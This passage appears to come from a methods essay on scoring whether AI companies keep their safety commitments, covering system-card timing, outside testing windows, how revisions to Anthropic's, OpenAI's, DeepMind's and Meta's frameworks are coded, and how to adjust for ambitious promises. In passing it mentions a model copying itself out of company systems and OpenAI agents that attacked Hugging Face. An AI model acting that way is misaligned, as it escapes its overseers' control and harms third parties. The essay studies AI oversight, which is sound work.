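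Corrections made after publication need a separate column. SpaceXAI corrected its *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 five days after publishing it, changing the results of four evaluations, including self-harm and the MASK test of lying. OpenAI revised the Astra card after six days, adding that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. A correction may mean that the company rushed the first version, or that someone there noticed a mistake and felt free to say so. Both companies published a list of changes, as one would hope from a good safety culture, and researchers shouldn't count that against them.

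### Testing time before release

A company that knows researchers are timing its system cards can publish them on day 0 in several ways. It can delay the model until the card is ready, which is the best outcome. It can also start writing earlier, or cut testing short to have results in time. Cutting testing short would reduce the company's lag but make the release less safe.

One way to detect this is to record how long outside evaluators had with the model before its release. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collects the periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed:

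- METR had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5, and OpenAI gave it access four weeks before the release in August 2025.
- METR had seven days with GPT-4.5, and the version it tested was an earlier one than the public got.
- SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026.
- The UK institute had eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days for Claude Opus 4.6.

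The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. None of the four had that much actual testing time.

A prompt system card doesn't guarantee unhurried testing. OpenAI published o3's card on release day, so the lag was zero, but METR noted that it had evaluated o3 and o4-mini in "only three weeks". Claude Opus 4.6 is a starker example. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of it because developing the necessary experiments would have taken significant time. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card. The lag reflects neither that openness nor the limited caution that the testing schedule suggests.

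Testing time is also an imperfect measure because it covers only outside evaluators, and a company may have tested the model internally for months. Evaluators given seven days of access may not have worked on all seven. For many models, neither the company nor the evaluators have disclosed any figure. The list was compiled largely with Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked by its author, which is a good reason to check its numbers against the original system cards before using them.

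Even so, testing time and the content score are worth recording alongside the lag for every release. If a culture survey predicts how quickly companies publish but not how long they let others test or how much they report, it may only measure how well organized the companies are.

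## Coding changes to safety frameworks

A company can raise its adherence rate by withdrawing promises before it breaks them. For example, a hypothetical company has twenty promises due next year and will break five of them. Its adherence rate will be 75% if it leaves all twenty in place, but 100% if it withdraws those five this December, even if it otherwise behaves the same way.

Counting revised promises separately exposes this trick, but doesn't distinguish between kinds of revision. A company may also revise its framework to add a risk it had overlooked or to replace a test that doesn't work. The researcher therefore has to record how each revision changed the company's obligations, how openly the company made it, and how soon the old wording would have applied.

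### Comparing two versions

The coder splits both versions of the framework into clauses, then looks for a counterpart to each old clause in the new version to find deletions, and for a counterpart to each new clause in the old version to find additions. A coder who skips the second search will make companies look worse than they are, because deletions will be counted and additions missed.

Each change gets one of four codes. The examples come from Anthropic's log of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it updated four times between April and July 2026.

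| Code | What the new text requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | More than the old text | Version 3.2 gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults, the power to approve external reviewers |
| Weaker | Less than the old text | Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance |
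| Neutral | The same as the old text | Version 3.1 states that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it |
| Unclear | More in one way and less in another, or something people could dispute | Version 3.3 revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and the log doesn't indicate in which direction |

A new definition can weaken a promise even if the promise's wording stays the same. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a model reached the threshold for automated research if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean that researchers become twice as productive, or that AI capabilities improve twice as fast. Version 3.1 uses the second meaning, and Anthropic says this did not significantly change the policy. But progress also depends on computing power, so researchers' productivity would probably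 double before overall progress did, which makes the threshold harder to reach under the second meaning. The change is neutral if Anthropic intended that meaning all along and a weakening if it didn't, so the best code is "unclear".

Coders should see the two clauses in each pair in random order, without knowing which is older, and decide which demands more of the developer. Otherwise, a coder who has read that AI companies are abandoning their promises will tend to judge the newer clause weaker.

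For openness, the coder records whether the company announced the change, only listed it in a change log, or left outsiders to find it. Change logs can be incomplete. Anthropic's log for its October 2024 rewrite describes only "the most notable changes". An outsider who compared the texts in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noticed one that the log doesn't mention. The old policy was about "containment", which was supposed to cover the risk that a model copies itself out of the company's systems, while the new one covered only security. (The same comparison adds that the old policy hardly dealt with this risk at the third safety level anyway.)

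The last field is the number of days from when the new version takes effect to the first event that would have triggered the old clause. For version 3.4, the number is 37, because Anthropic published its next risk report 37 days after that version took effect, and the old rule about sharing reports with staff would have applied to it.

### The changes just before the first use of ASL-3

Anthropic's policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-3 is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first used ASL-3 on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had changed the policy twice in the previous eight weeks.

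Version 2.1 took effect on March 31, 52 days before the release. It dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic developed models at the level below (for example, to define ASL-4 tests by the time it had an ASL-3 model). Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities don't come neatly grouped in levels, and it promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That promise is looser, so the change is a weakening. Version 2.1 also added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs, which is a strengthening.

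Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the dropped commitment on the day of the release. "Quietly" is only partly fair, because the change log in version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes the sentence "We have decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations". But the summary on Anthropic's website, which more people probably read, mentions the new promise without mentioning the dropped one. Obsolete later added a clarification that a marked-up copy linked from the website discussed the change. The right code is "listed in a change log", with a note that the summary omitted the change.

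It is also debatable whether the old clause would have applied to Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 protections* says that Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without being sure that the model needed them. And since October 2024, the policy had used "ASL" for sets of safeguards rather than for models, so Anthropic could argue that no model counted as an ASL-3 model. The interval is 52 days under the strict reading, but under the lenient reading the release never triggered the clause.

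Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on May 14, eight days before the release. It narrowed the group of people against whom ASL-3 security must protect a model's weights. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while version 2.2 excludes all "sophisticated" insiders. It defines these by access rather than skill, as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

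Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that people who want help with weapons are more likely to get around a model's refusals than to obtain stolen weights, and that few employees could steal them. The new text requires less, so the code is "weaker", though both arguments are sensible points about risk. Outsiders can't tell how much less it requires, because they don't know how many employees have the relevant access.

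The eight-day gap looks bad because it is what one would expect if Anthropic could not meet its own standard in time and lowered it. But people also read a rule most closely when they are about to apply it for the first time, and may only then notice that it requires something with little benefit. Anthropic had acknowledged months earlier, at the launch of Claude Sonnet 3.7, that its next models might need ASL-3, so it knew the rule might soon apply. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to know who proposed the change, when they proposed it, and whether Anthropic could have met the old standard on May 22.

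### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

The best-known revision, Anthropic's, took effect on February 24, 2026. The company's original policy said that the safety levels implicitly required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling ran too far ahead of safety, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 2.2 specified that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place.

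Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no such general rule and commits Anthropic to delaying a model only in certain scenarios that depend on its competitors. Anthropic now recommends the strictest safety standards for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" them on its own. The table compares the main clauses of the two versions.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Code |
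|---|---|---|---|
| Training without adequate security | Pause until ASL-3 security is in place | Delay only in scenarios that depend on competitors | Weaker |
| Existing models without adequate safeguards | As a last resort, withdraw the model or delete its weights | No matching clause | Weaker |
| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Define them before training or deploying a model that reaches the threshold | Company plans, plus recommendations for the industry | Weaker |
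| Cyberattack capabilities | Test for them and document important results | No matching clause | Weaker |
| Publicity about staff reports of noncompliance | Release information periodically | Anthropic "may provide public notice" of serious cases | Weaker |
| Channels for those reports | The Responsible Scaling Officer, with a route to the board for complaints about that officer | More than one recipient, and quarterly updates to the board | Stronger |
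| Reporting on risk | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when a model comes out | A risk report on all public models every three to six months | Stronger |
| Outside review | Ask experts for input | Full public review when a heavily redacted report covers highly capable models | Stronger |
| What most staff can read | Summaries of the reports | The full risk reports | Stronger |
| Plans for better safeguards | Publish plans | Publish a roadmap of specific goals and grade progress openly | Stronger, but an aim |
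| Protections against simpler chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better | Neutral |

The five weakenings and five strengthenings would give a net score of zero, which would be misleading. All five strengthenings concern reporting, review and planning, while three of the weakened clauses could have stopped Anthropic from training a dangerous model or keeping it in use. The researcher should report weakenings and strengthenings separately, and distinguish clauses that restrict what a company may do from those that require it to explain itself. The roadmap goals belong in the tally of aims because Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments".

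The coder also shouldn't overstate the old pledge. The explicit rule about pausing named only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had put in place by May 2025. For more dangerous models, version 2.2 relied on the general pledge in its introduction not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer behaved recklessly. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky's post about the rewrite, argued that the policy had clearly been presented as unconditional, so the change was "massive". Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. The code is "weaker" on either reading, but the readings differ on how much Anthropic gave up.

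Nobody can yet fill in the number of days for the pause, so the coder should leave the field open and look for evidence in later system cards. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that this ability was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. If the model had crossed that threshold, the old policy would have required a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level, but not a pause, because the necessary security was already in place. A pause would have become likely only at a higher threshold, and a company that has dropped a threshold has little reason to keep testing models against it.

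Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite in a public post explaining its reasoning, so the openness code is "announced". In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to record "any differences from the prior draft" in the change log, but the entry for version 3.0 has only two sentences, one describing the update as "a comprehensive rewrite" and one linking to a summary. Anthropic's website offers marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.4, but lists none for 3.0. The link is enough to keep the promise under a lenient reading, but under a strict one Anthropic kept it in form only.

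### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework also included both a weakening and a strengthening. The revision weakened the framework by dropping persuasion, one of four areas of dangerous capability in the original version of December 2023. METR lists only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement for the new version. The new requirement for misalignment safeguards on models with High cyber capability, which is at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, is a strengthening.

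The main deployment rule is harder to code. Under the 2023 text, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. Under the 2025 text, it can deploy a model with High capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Both rules depend on OpenAI's judgment of its own safeguards, so "unclear" seems the right code.

In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules. An announcement doesn't change the rules, so the coder should keep scoring OpenAI against the old text and wait for the new wording before coding the change.

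Google DeepMind expanded its framework's coverage of persuasion, whereas OpenAI reduced its own. Version 3.0 of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has thresholds for harmful manipulation, which the first version, from 2024, did not. Version 3.0 also has thresholds for misalignment. In the most important clause of its framework, Meta promises that it "will stop development" if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. METR still quoted that clause in December 2025.

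In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. According to Axios, they called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents, and five of the companies also filled in a survey.

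The reviewers aren't neutral. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. This is a reason to check the finding against the texts, which are publicly available.

The reviewers' finding of a weakening holds up for Anthropic. It needs more checking for the other three companies, because METR found in December 2025 that all four frameworks contained conditions for halting both deployment and development. The reviewers may have meant changes made in the following seven months, or earlier changes that softened a condition without removing it. The coder should record a weakening only after finding both versions of the framework and the clause that changed. A count based only on the reviewers' sentence would give all four companies the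 same score, even if one deleted its commitment and another only reworded it.

Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) says in its summary of the review that leading companies "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. "Quietly" is wrong for Anthropic's pledge to pause, because the company disclosed the change in the public post and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discussed the decision with Time, as Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports.

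### Reasons to revise a framework

Companies said from the start that they would revise their frameworks. All twelve frameworks that METR examined include a process for updates, and Anthropic calls its policy "a living document". The first frameworks were guesses about technology that didn't exist yet, so a company that never corrected its framework would be following rules its own staff knew were wrong.

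Some weakenings may improve safety. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days past the required three-month interval. It then doubled the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had made teams run frequent evaluations at the expense of better ones. This could well be true, but a company that simply found the deadline inconvenient would give the same explanation. The late evaluations still count as "kept late" under the old deadline, and the longer interval counts as a weakening because it requires fewer tests.

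Karnofsky's more ambitious defence of version 3.0 is that he expects people to be more honest about risk without the old policy's automatic penalty. Under that policy, if Anthropic found that a model had crossed certain thresholds, it might have had to slow down at enormous commercial cost while its competitors carried on. The people judging whether a model had crossed a threshold knew this, and according to Gallagher, Karnofsky described the resulting pressure to declare capabilities absent.

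The argument is plausible because these judgments involve a lot of discretion. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When assessments are that subjective, a strong incentive could change the conclusion without anyone lying.

If Karnofsky is right, the adherence rate is also flawed, because a company can avoid a burdensome promise by deciding that its trigger never occurred. The coder will then score the promise as "not yet due". Strict conditional promises could therefore make a company look reliable while making its risk assessments worse. Researchers should note who decides whether a trigger has occurred, and put less weight on a clean record if the company makes that decision itself.

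But the argument doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop the pledge. It could have kept the consequence and let someone with nothing to lose from a "yes" make the judgment. Version 3.0 moves slightly in this direction, but it requires full outside review only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models, and it leaves the final decision with Anthropic. Karnofsky also isn't impartial, since he led the work on the new policy and had pushed for the change for about a year.

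GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* narrowly sides with Anthropic, arguing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company won't follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A company that drops a promise because it would not have kept it is being honest, but it also reveals how much weight it would have given safety when the promise became hard to keep. That is relevant to researchers assessing the company's culture, even if dropping the promise was a sensible decision.

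### Credit for openness

One might want to go easier on companies that weaken their promises openly. Anthropic's record is a useful test of this idea.

| Weakening | How Anthropic disclosed it | Days until the old clause would have applied |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0: evaluations every six months instead of three | Announced, along with the missed deadline | None; Anthropic had just missed the old deadline |
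| 2.1: no duty to define the next level's tests in advance | In the change log, but not in the website's summary | 52, under the strict reading |
| 2.2: more insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | In the change log and on the website, as "minor" | 8 |
| 3.0: no general pledge to pause | Announced, with reasons | Unknown |
| 3.4: fewer staff entitled to the full risk reports | On the website, with other changes | At most 37 |

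Disclosing a change should never reduce its weakening score. Anthropic disclosed all five weakenings in some form, so if disclosure cancelled a weakening, its policy would show none since 2023. Any company could then drop every promise it had made without affecting its score if it announced each change. Anthropic had also promised to publish its changes, so disclosure already counts as a kept promise elsewhere on the list, and crediting it here would count it twice.

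Openness is still worth recording in its own column, because a company whose staff can admit unwelcome facts in public may be one where they can also raise them with a manager. It is stronger evidence when the company could have kept the change secret. Anthropic could not easily have removed its most famous promise without anyone noticing, so its announcement in February 2026 is weak evidence of candour. Its admission about the three-day delay is better evidence, since outsiders would probably never have found out. Version 3.0 unfortunately dropped the promise to release information about staff reports of noncompliance, which outsiders would also be unlikely to discover on their own.

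Researchers can check whether the two columns measure different things by surveying staff about candour and the priority of safety over deadlines, then seeing which answers predict disclosure and which predict weakenings over the following year. If the survey predicts only disclosure, it probably measures how freely people talk, and a company could score well on it while steadily promising less. The result would be rough, because there are only about a dozen frameworks with a few revisions each. The script that saves system cards every day should save the frameworks too, or researchers will miss the changes that companies didn't disclose.

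The coder records an openly announced weakening as "weaker" for direction and "announced" for openness. The official adherence rate excludes the promise if the company withdrew it before the trigger. The coder also keeps scoring the company against the old wording for twelve months. The company in the opening example would have an official rate of 100% and a rate of 75% under its original text. If it had withdrawn the five promises but still done what they required, both rates would be 100%, which seems fair because only its text would have changed.

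## Correcting for how much was promised

A developer can avoid breaking difficult promises by not making them. Suppose developer A makes 20 promises and keeps 15. Developer B makes only five of the same promises and keeps them all, and A also keeps those five. Their adherence rates are 75% for A and 100% for B, so B looks more reliable. But A broke only promises that B never made, so B's higher rate comes entirely from promising less.

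Commitment ambition is how much a developer's promises demand of it, which depends on how many there are, how strict they are and how much they cost to keep. A researcher who ignores it when testing a culture measure may get the wrong sign for the correlation between that measure and promise-keeping, as an example with three more invented companies shows.

| Company | Culture survey | Easy promises kept | Hard promises kept | All promises kept |
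|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3.2 | 17 of 20 (85%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| D | 3.8 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| E | 4.4 | 19 of 20 (95%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |

The companies with higher survey scores kept a larger share of both their easy and their hard promises, yet their overall rates are lower. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it arises because E, the company with the best culture, made 30 hard promises while C made only four. A researcher who saw only the overall rates in the last column would conclude that the survey was uninformative or even misleading.

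The opposite bias is also possible. If companies with weak safety cultures make grand promises for publicity and then break them, the survey will seem to predict reliability better than it does.

The ambition of a company's commitments is a confounder only if it also affects the survey results, for example because staff who have read an impressive framework rate their employer more highly. If a good culture led the company to promise more, ambition is an effect of culture, and correcting for it discards some of the evidence. This is a reason to record ambition as well as adjust for it.

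### What happened to corporate climate targets

There are too few frontier developers to show whether ambitious promises fail more often. But thousands of companies have set targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, some much harder to meet than others, and researchers have tracked the outcomes.

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. They used the companies' own reports to CDP, the largest source of corporate climate disclosures, and included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either a company's direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it buys. By 2021, 633 companies (61%) had met their targets and 88 (8%) had failed. The other 320 (31%) had stopped reporting on the target without disclosing the outcome.

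Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) describes one target that disappeared this way. When 2020 arrived, Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements. It had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

The success rate depends heavily on how a researcher treats the disappeared targets. Leaving them out gives 88%, while counting them all as failures gives 61%. Jiang and colleagues could check some of them against the emissions the companies later reported, and found that 63% of those companies would have missed their targets. If that share held for all 320 disappeared targets, the success rate would be about 72%. Some of the companies had replaced their target with a more ambitious one, though, so a disappearance isn't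 always an evasion.

On whether harder targets fail more often, three studies give three different answers:

- Jiang and colleagues found no association between a target's ambition and failure.
- Bolay, Bjørn and colleagues (2024), in *What drives companies' progress on their emission reduction targets?*, found that companies with more ambitious targets made less progress. They analysed 4,341 targets from 2,975 companies. The exception was ambitious targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks whether targets are consistent with limiting global warming.
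- Ioannou, Li and Serafeim (2016), in *The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion*, found that companies with harder targets completed a higher percentage of them.

The studies differed in whether they measured the final outcome, progress along the way, or the percentage completed. The companies may also have changed. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set their targets later tended to have worse environmental performance. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target by 2025, so we can no longer infer much from a company having one. Perhaps the early companies chose hard targets because they meant to reach them and many of the later ones chose them because everyone else had, but this is only a guess.

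The study by Jiang and colleagues also has a problem similar to the one with developers A and B. It classified a company with several targets as failed if the company missed any of them. A company that met three targets and missed one therefore counts as a failure, while one that met its only target counts as a success.

Researchers who study AI developers can't take a correction from this literature, such as subtracting five points from a company's expected rate for each hard promise, because even the direction of the effect is uncertain. They have to use their own data to account for how ambitious the promises are, and each way of doing so has a drawback.

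### Comparing only shared promises

The simplest remedy is to compare companies only on promises they all made, which gives both A and B a score of 100%. The 2023 White House commitments allow this comparison, and Wang and colleagues found large differences between companies on them. The September 2026 accord is even more suitable because most of its milestones have dates.

Comparing companies only on the promises they share leaves out most of the record, including the most revealing part. A joint text has to be acceptable to every company that signs it, so its promises will tend to be easier than those the boldest company would make alone. If every company keeps them, there is no difference between companies for the culture measure to predict. Safety frameworks add little to the shared list because they differ so much that it is difficult to check one company against another, as Pistillo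 (2025) points out in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*.

A shared promise may also require more of some companies than of others. Wang and colleagues note that it makes little sense to ask companies that largely don't develop models to protect model weights better.

Even the White House commitments didn't cover the same models for every company. They first applied to models more powerful than any on the market, but when eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the company's own best. If each company is held to the text it signed, Cohere, one of the eight, has to publish a safety report whenever it releases a model more powerful than its previous best. Meta, which signed earlier, has to publish one only when its model is more powerful than any on the market.

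### Weighting promises by difficulty

Giving hard promises more weight still counts every promise, but the obvious way of doing it lowers A's score further below B's. Suppose each of the five shared promises counts for one point and each of A's other 15 counts for three. A has then kept 35 of 50 points, or 70%, down from its original 75%, while B still has 100%.

A better method compares each company with what an average developer would have done with the same promises. If developers usually keep 95% of easy promises and 50% of hard ones, an average developer would have kept 12.25 of A's 20 promises and 4.75 of B's five. A kept 2.75 more than expected and B kept 0.25 more, so A scores higher. Hospital comparisons similarly adjust death rates for how ill the patients were.

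The researcher still needs to know how hard each promise is. Item response models, which testing companies use to score exams, estimate this from the results. In the simplest one, the Rasch model, each company has a reliability *r*, each promise has a difficulty *d*, and the chance that the company keeps the promise depends only on the gap between them:

P(kept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − d))

A company has a 50% chance of keeping a promise if its reliability equals the promise's difficulty. The chance is 88% if its reliability is two units higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. The model estimates all the reliabilities and difficulties together, so a promise's estimated difficulty rises when reliable companies break it, and a company's estimated reliability rises when it keeps hard promises.

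Only about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks, whereas an exam may have thousands of candidates. If nine of twelve companies keep a promise, the share that would keep it in the long run could plausibly be anything from 43% to 95%, which is too wide a range to show whether the promise is easy or fairly hard to keep. If all twelve keep it, the model yields no estimate of how easy it was.

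Promises that only one company made are an even bigger problem. Only A made the other 15, so the data can't show whether A broke five of them because they were hard or because A is unreliable. The model's estimates then depend on the promises that several companies made, which is what the researcher was trying to avoid. Companies also choose their own promises, whereas exam candidates usually answer the questions they are given. A company tends to promise what it finds easy, which might be very hard for a competitor.

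With so few companies, it is probably better for a panel to rate each promise as easy, medium or hard before it falls due, based on the staff time, delay and lost revenue it would involve. The researcher can then estimate one average for each level, which is much more stable than an estimate for every promise. The result depends on the panel's judgment, so the researcher should check whether a second panel gives similar ratings.

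The ratings also need a date, because new laws can change the consequences of breaking a promise. Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem for climate researchers in *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*. It is hard to separate the emissions a company cut voluntarily from those that carbon prices and regulations would have made it cut anyway.

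### Scoring conduct whatever was promised

A researcher can also score companies on what they did, whether or not they promised it, so that a company gains nothing by promising less. Suppose the checklist is the 20 things that A promised, and B did the five that it also promised and three of the other 15. B's conduct score is then 8 out of 20, or 40%, compared with 75% for A.

Scoring every company against the same checklist doesn't measure whether companies keep their word, because a company that openly said it wouldn't do something gets the same score as one that promised to do it and didn't. The choice of checklist matters too, since a list copied from one company's commitments favours that company. A neutral body could write the standard, but companies would still disagree with it, sometimes for good reasons.

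There is also less evidence about practices a company never promised. B has no reason to publish proof that it follows them, so many of its entries would be "cannot be verified". A conduct score is useful as a second criterion, especially for practices outsiders can see, such as publishing dangerous-capability results with a release. It shouldn't replace the adherence rate.

### Scoring ambition separately

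The researcher can instead give each company two scores, one for ambition and one for adherence. A is then rated ambitious and fairly reliable, and B modest and completely reliable. This suits the climate evidence, and Bolay and colleagues recommend that investors look at both a target's ambition and the progress towards it. Two scores don't produce a ranking. They also create two chances of finding a correlation with the culture measure, so the researcher has to declare in advance which result counts as the main test.

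Counting promises is a poor way to score ambition, because ten trivial promises would beat one to halt development. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* offers a more detailed method. The researchers, from SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, sorted their 65 criteria into four dimensions that count equally:

- identifying risks, including ones nobody has listed yet;
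- analysing them, which includes stating how much risk is acceptable;
- treating them, for example with information security and safeguards against misuse;
- governance, such as who makes decisions and who audits them.

The researchers weighted the criteria within each dimension by how important they judged each one to be. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% if it addresses the criterion moderately well, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A commitment worded as "we may consider" scores lower than one worded as "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions and another did it for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores.

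The last column below is the average of the three dimensions other than governance, calculated from the study's figures.

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Other three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 16% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 17% |
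| xAI | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 13% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 8% |

No framework comes close to meeting the standard, which the researchers describe as aspirational. A framework that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could promise much more by adopting provisions from each other's frameworks.

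The governance column matters because that dimension includes risk culture, such as the tone set by leaders and whether staff can speak up. A culture assessment that reads company documents will look for the same things, so the two scores wouldn't be separate. A researcher testing a culture measure should at least drop the criteria on risk culture. Dropping the whole dimension puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic and moves G42 from third place to fifth. (SaferAI contributed to writing G42's framework, as the study discloses.)

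A more basic weakness of any text-based score is that it gives a company credit for what it wrote, whether or not the company follows through. This would be a serious flaw in an adherence score but not in an ambition score, which is supposed to measure only the promise. However, the text doesn't fully show how demanding the promise is. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold but set it so high that no dangerous model would ever reach it.

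The score also leaves out how much a promise would cost the company to keep. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best framework came from a company outside the five that the researchers consider at the frontier. One explanation they offer is that other companies face less pressure to do what they write. A promise to halt development at a dangerous capability could cost Anthropic or OpenAI billions of dollars, but it costs almost nothing if a company's models are years away from that capability. The text score should therefore come with a panel's estimate of the cost.

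Researchers should score each version of a framework separately. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still had the pause pledge that version 3.0 removed. It used that policy rather than Anthropic's compliance framework because the policy was more comprehensive. Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 of its framework that a safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated", but in version 3.0 that it "may be updated if deemed necessary". The researchers lowered DeepMind's score for this change. Small differences in the overall scores mean little, so Anthropic's 34% and OpenAI's 33% don't show that Anthropic promised more.

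### How companies might respond to the score

If investors, regulators or journalists reward only adherence, companies will learn to promise little. Something similar may happen in executive pay, where many large American companies tie part of their executives' bonuses to environmental, social and governance (ESG) targets that the companies set themselves. Badawi and Bartlett (2024) examined the 2023 pay disclosures of S&P 500 companies in *ESG Overperformance?*. Of the 247 companies that reported how their executives had done, only six (2%) had missed all their ESG targets, whereas executives missed all their financial targets 22% of the time.

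In fiscal 2022, for example, a tenth of Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's target annual bonus depended on culture, diversity and sustainability. The board decided that he had greatly exceeded expectations and paid him 165% of that portion, about $1.24 million. It cited increases in the proportions of Asian, Hispanic and Black employees, none of which had risen by more than one percentage point.

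The most likely explanation for the high success rates is that many of the targets were easy. The executives could also have been very good at this part of their job, but Badawi and Bartlett found no significant association between meeting all the ESG targets and a company's past or later ESG ratings, though they acknowledge that the ratings may be poor measures. When companies did miss a target, it was often one that outsiders could check. Of the 59 companies that missed at least one, over a third had missed a worker safety measure, typically the injury rate they report to the government.

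Rewarding ambition alone has the opposite effect. NewClimate Institute, which studies climate policy, complains that companies get recognition for setting ambitious-sounding targets while few people check whether they meet them. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues found that media sentiment and environmental ratings improved after companies announced their 2020 targets, but missing those targets brought no significant penalty from investors, the media or rating agencies. The press covered only three of the 88 failures, and all three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. A company that says nothing about a missed target may therefore do better than one that reports it.

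Stricter rules don't necessarily solve this. In countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, 34% of the companies let their 2020 targets disappear, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure to meet a target may lose less by dropping it than by missing it, although the countries differ in many other ways. AI developers have a similar incentive now that California can fine them for not following their own frameworks.

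One could therefore argue that a modest promise a company keeps is more informative than an ambitious one it abandons. Outsiders can at least rely on the modest promise, whereas the ambitious one earned the company praise when it was new but left nobody any safer after the company dropped it. On this view, B deserves its 100%, and correcting for ambition rewards companies for making promises they don't keep.

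This is a good reason not to add the two scores together, since a company could then make up for broken promises by making more promises. But it is mostly wrong about how much a promise reveals. In the Rasch model, a promise provides *p*(1 − *p*) units of information about a company's reliability, where *p* is the chance that the company keeps it. A promise with a 95% chance provides 0.05 units and one with a 50% chance provides 0.25, so the harder promise reveals about five times as much, whether or not the company keeps it. A promise that almost nobody could keep reveals as little as one that almost everybody keeps. Researchers learn most from promises that are hard but feasible to keep, and B made none of these.

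The objection is stronger when a company abandons a promise before it falls due, because there is no outcome to learn from. Researchers can address this by scoring ambition only on commitments still in force when their deadline or trigger arrives. A company that announces a bold pledge and withdraws it a year later, before having to act on it, then gets no credit for it.

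## Separating competitive pressure from culture

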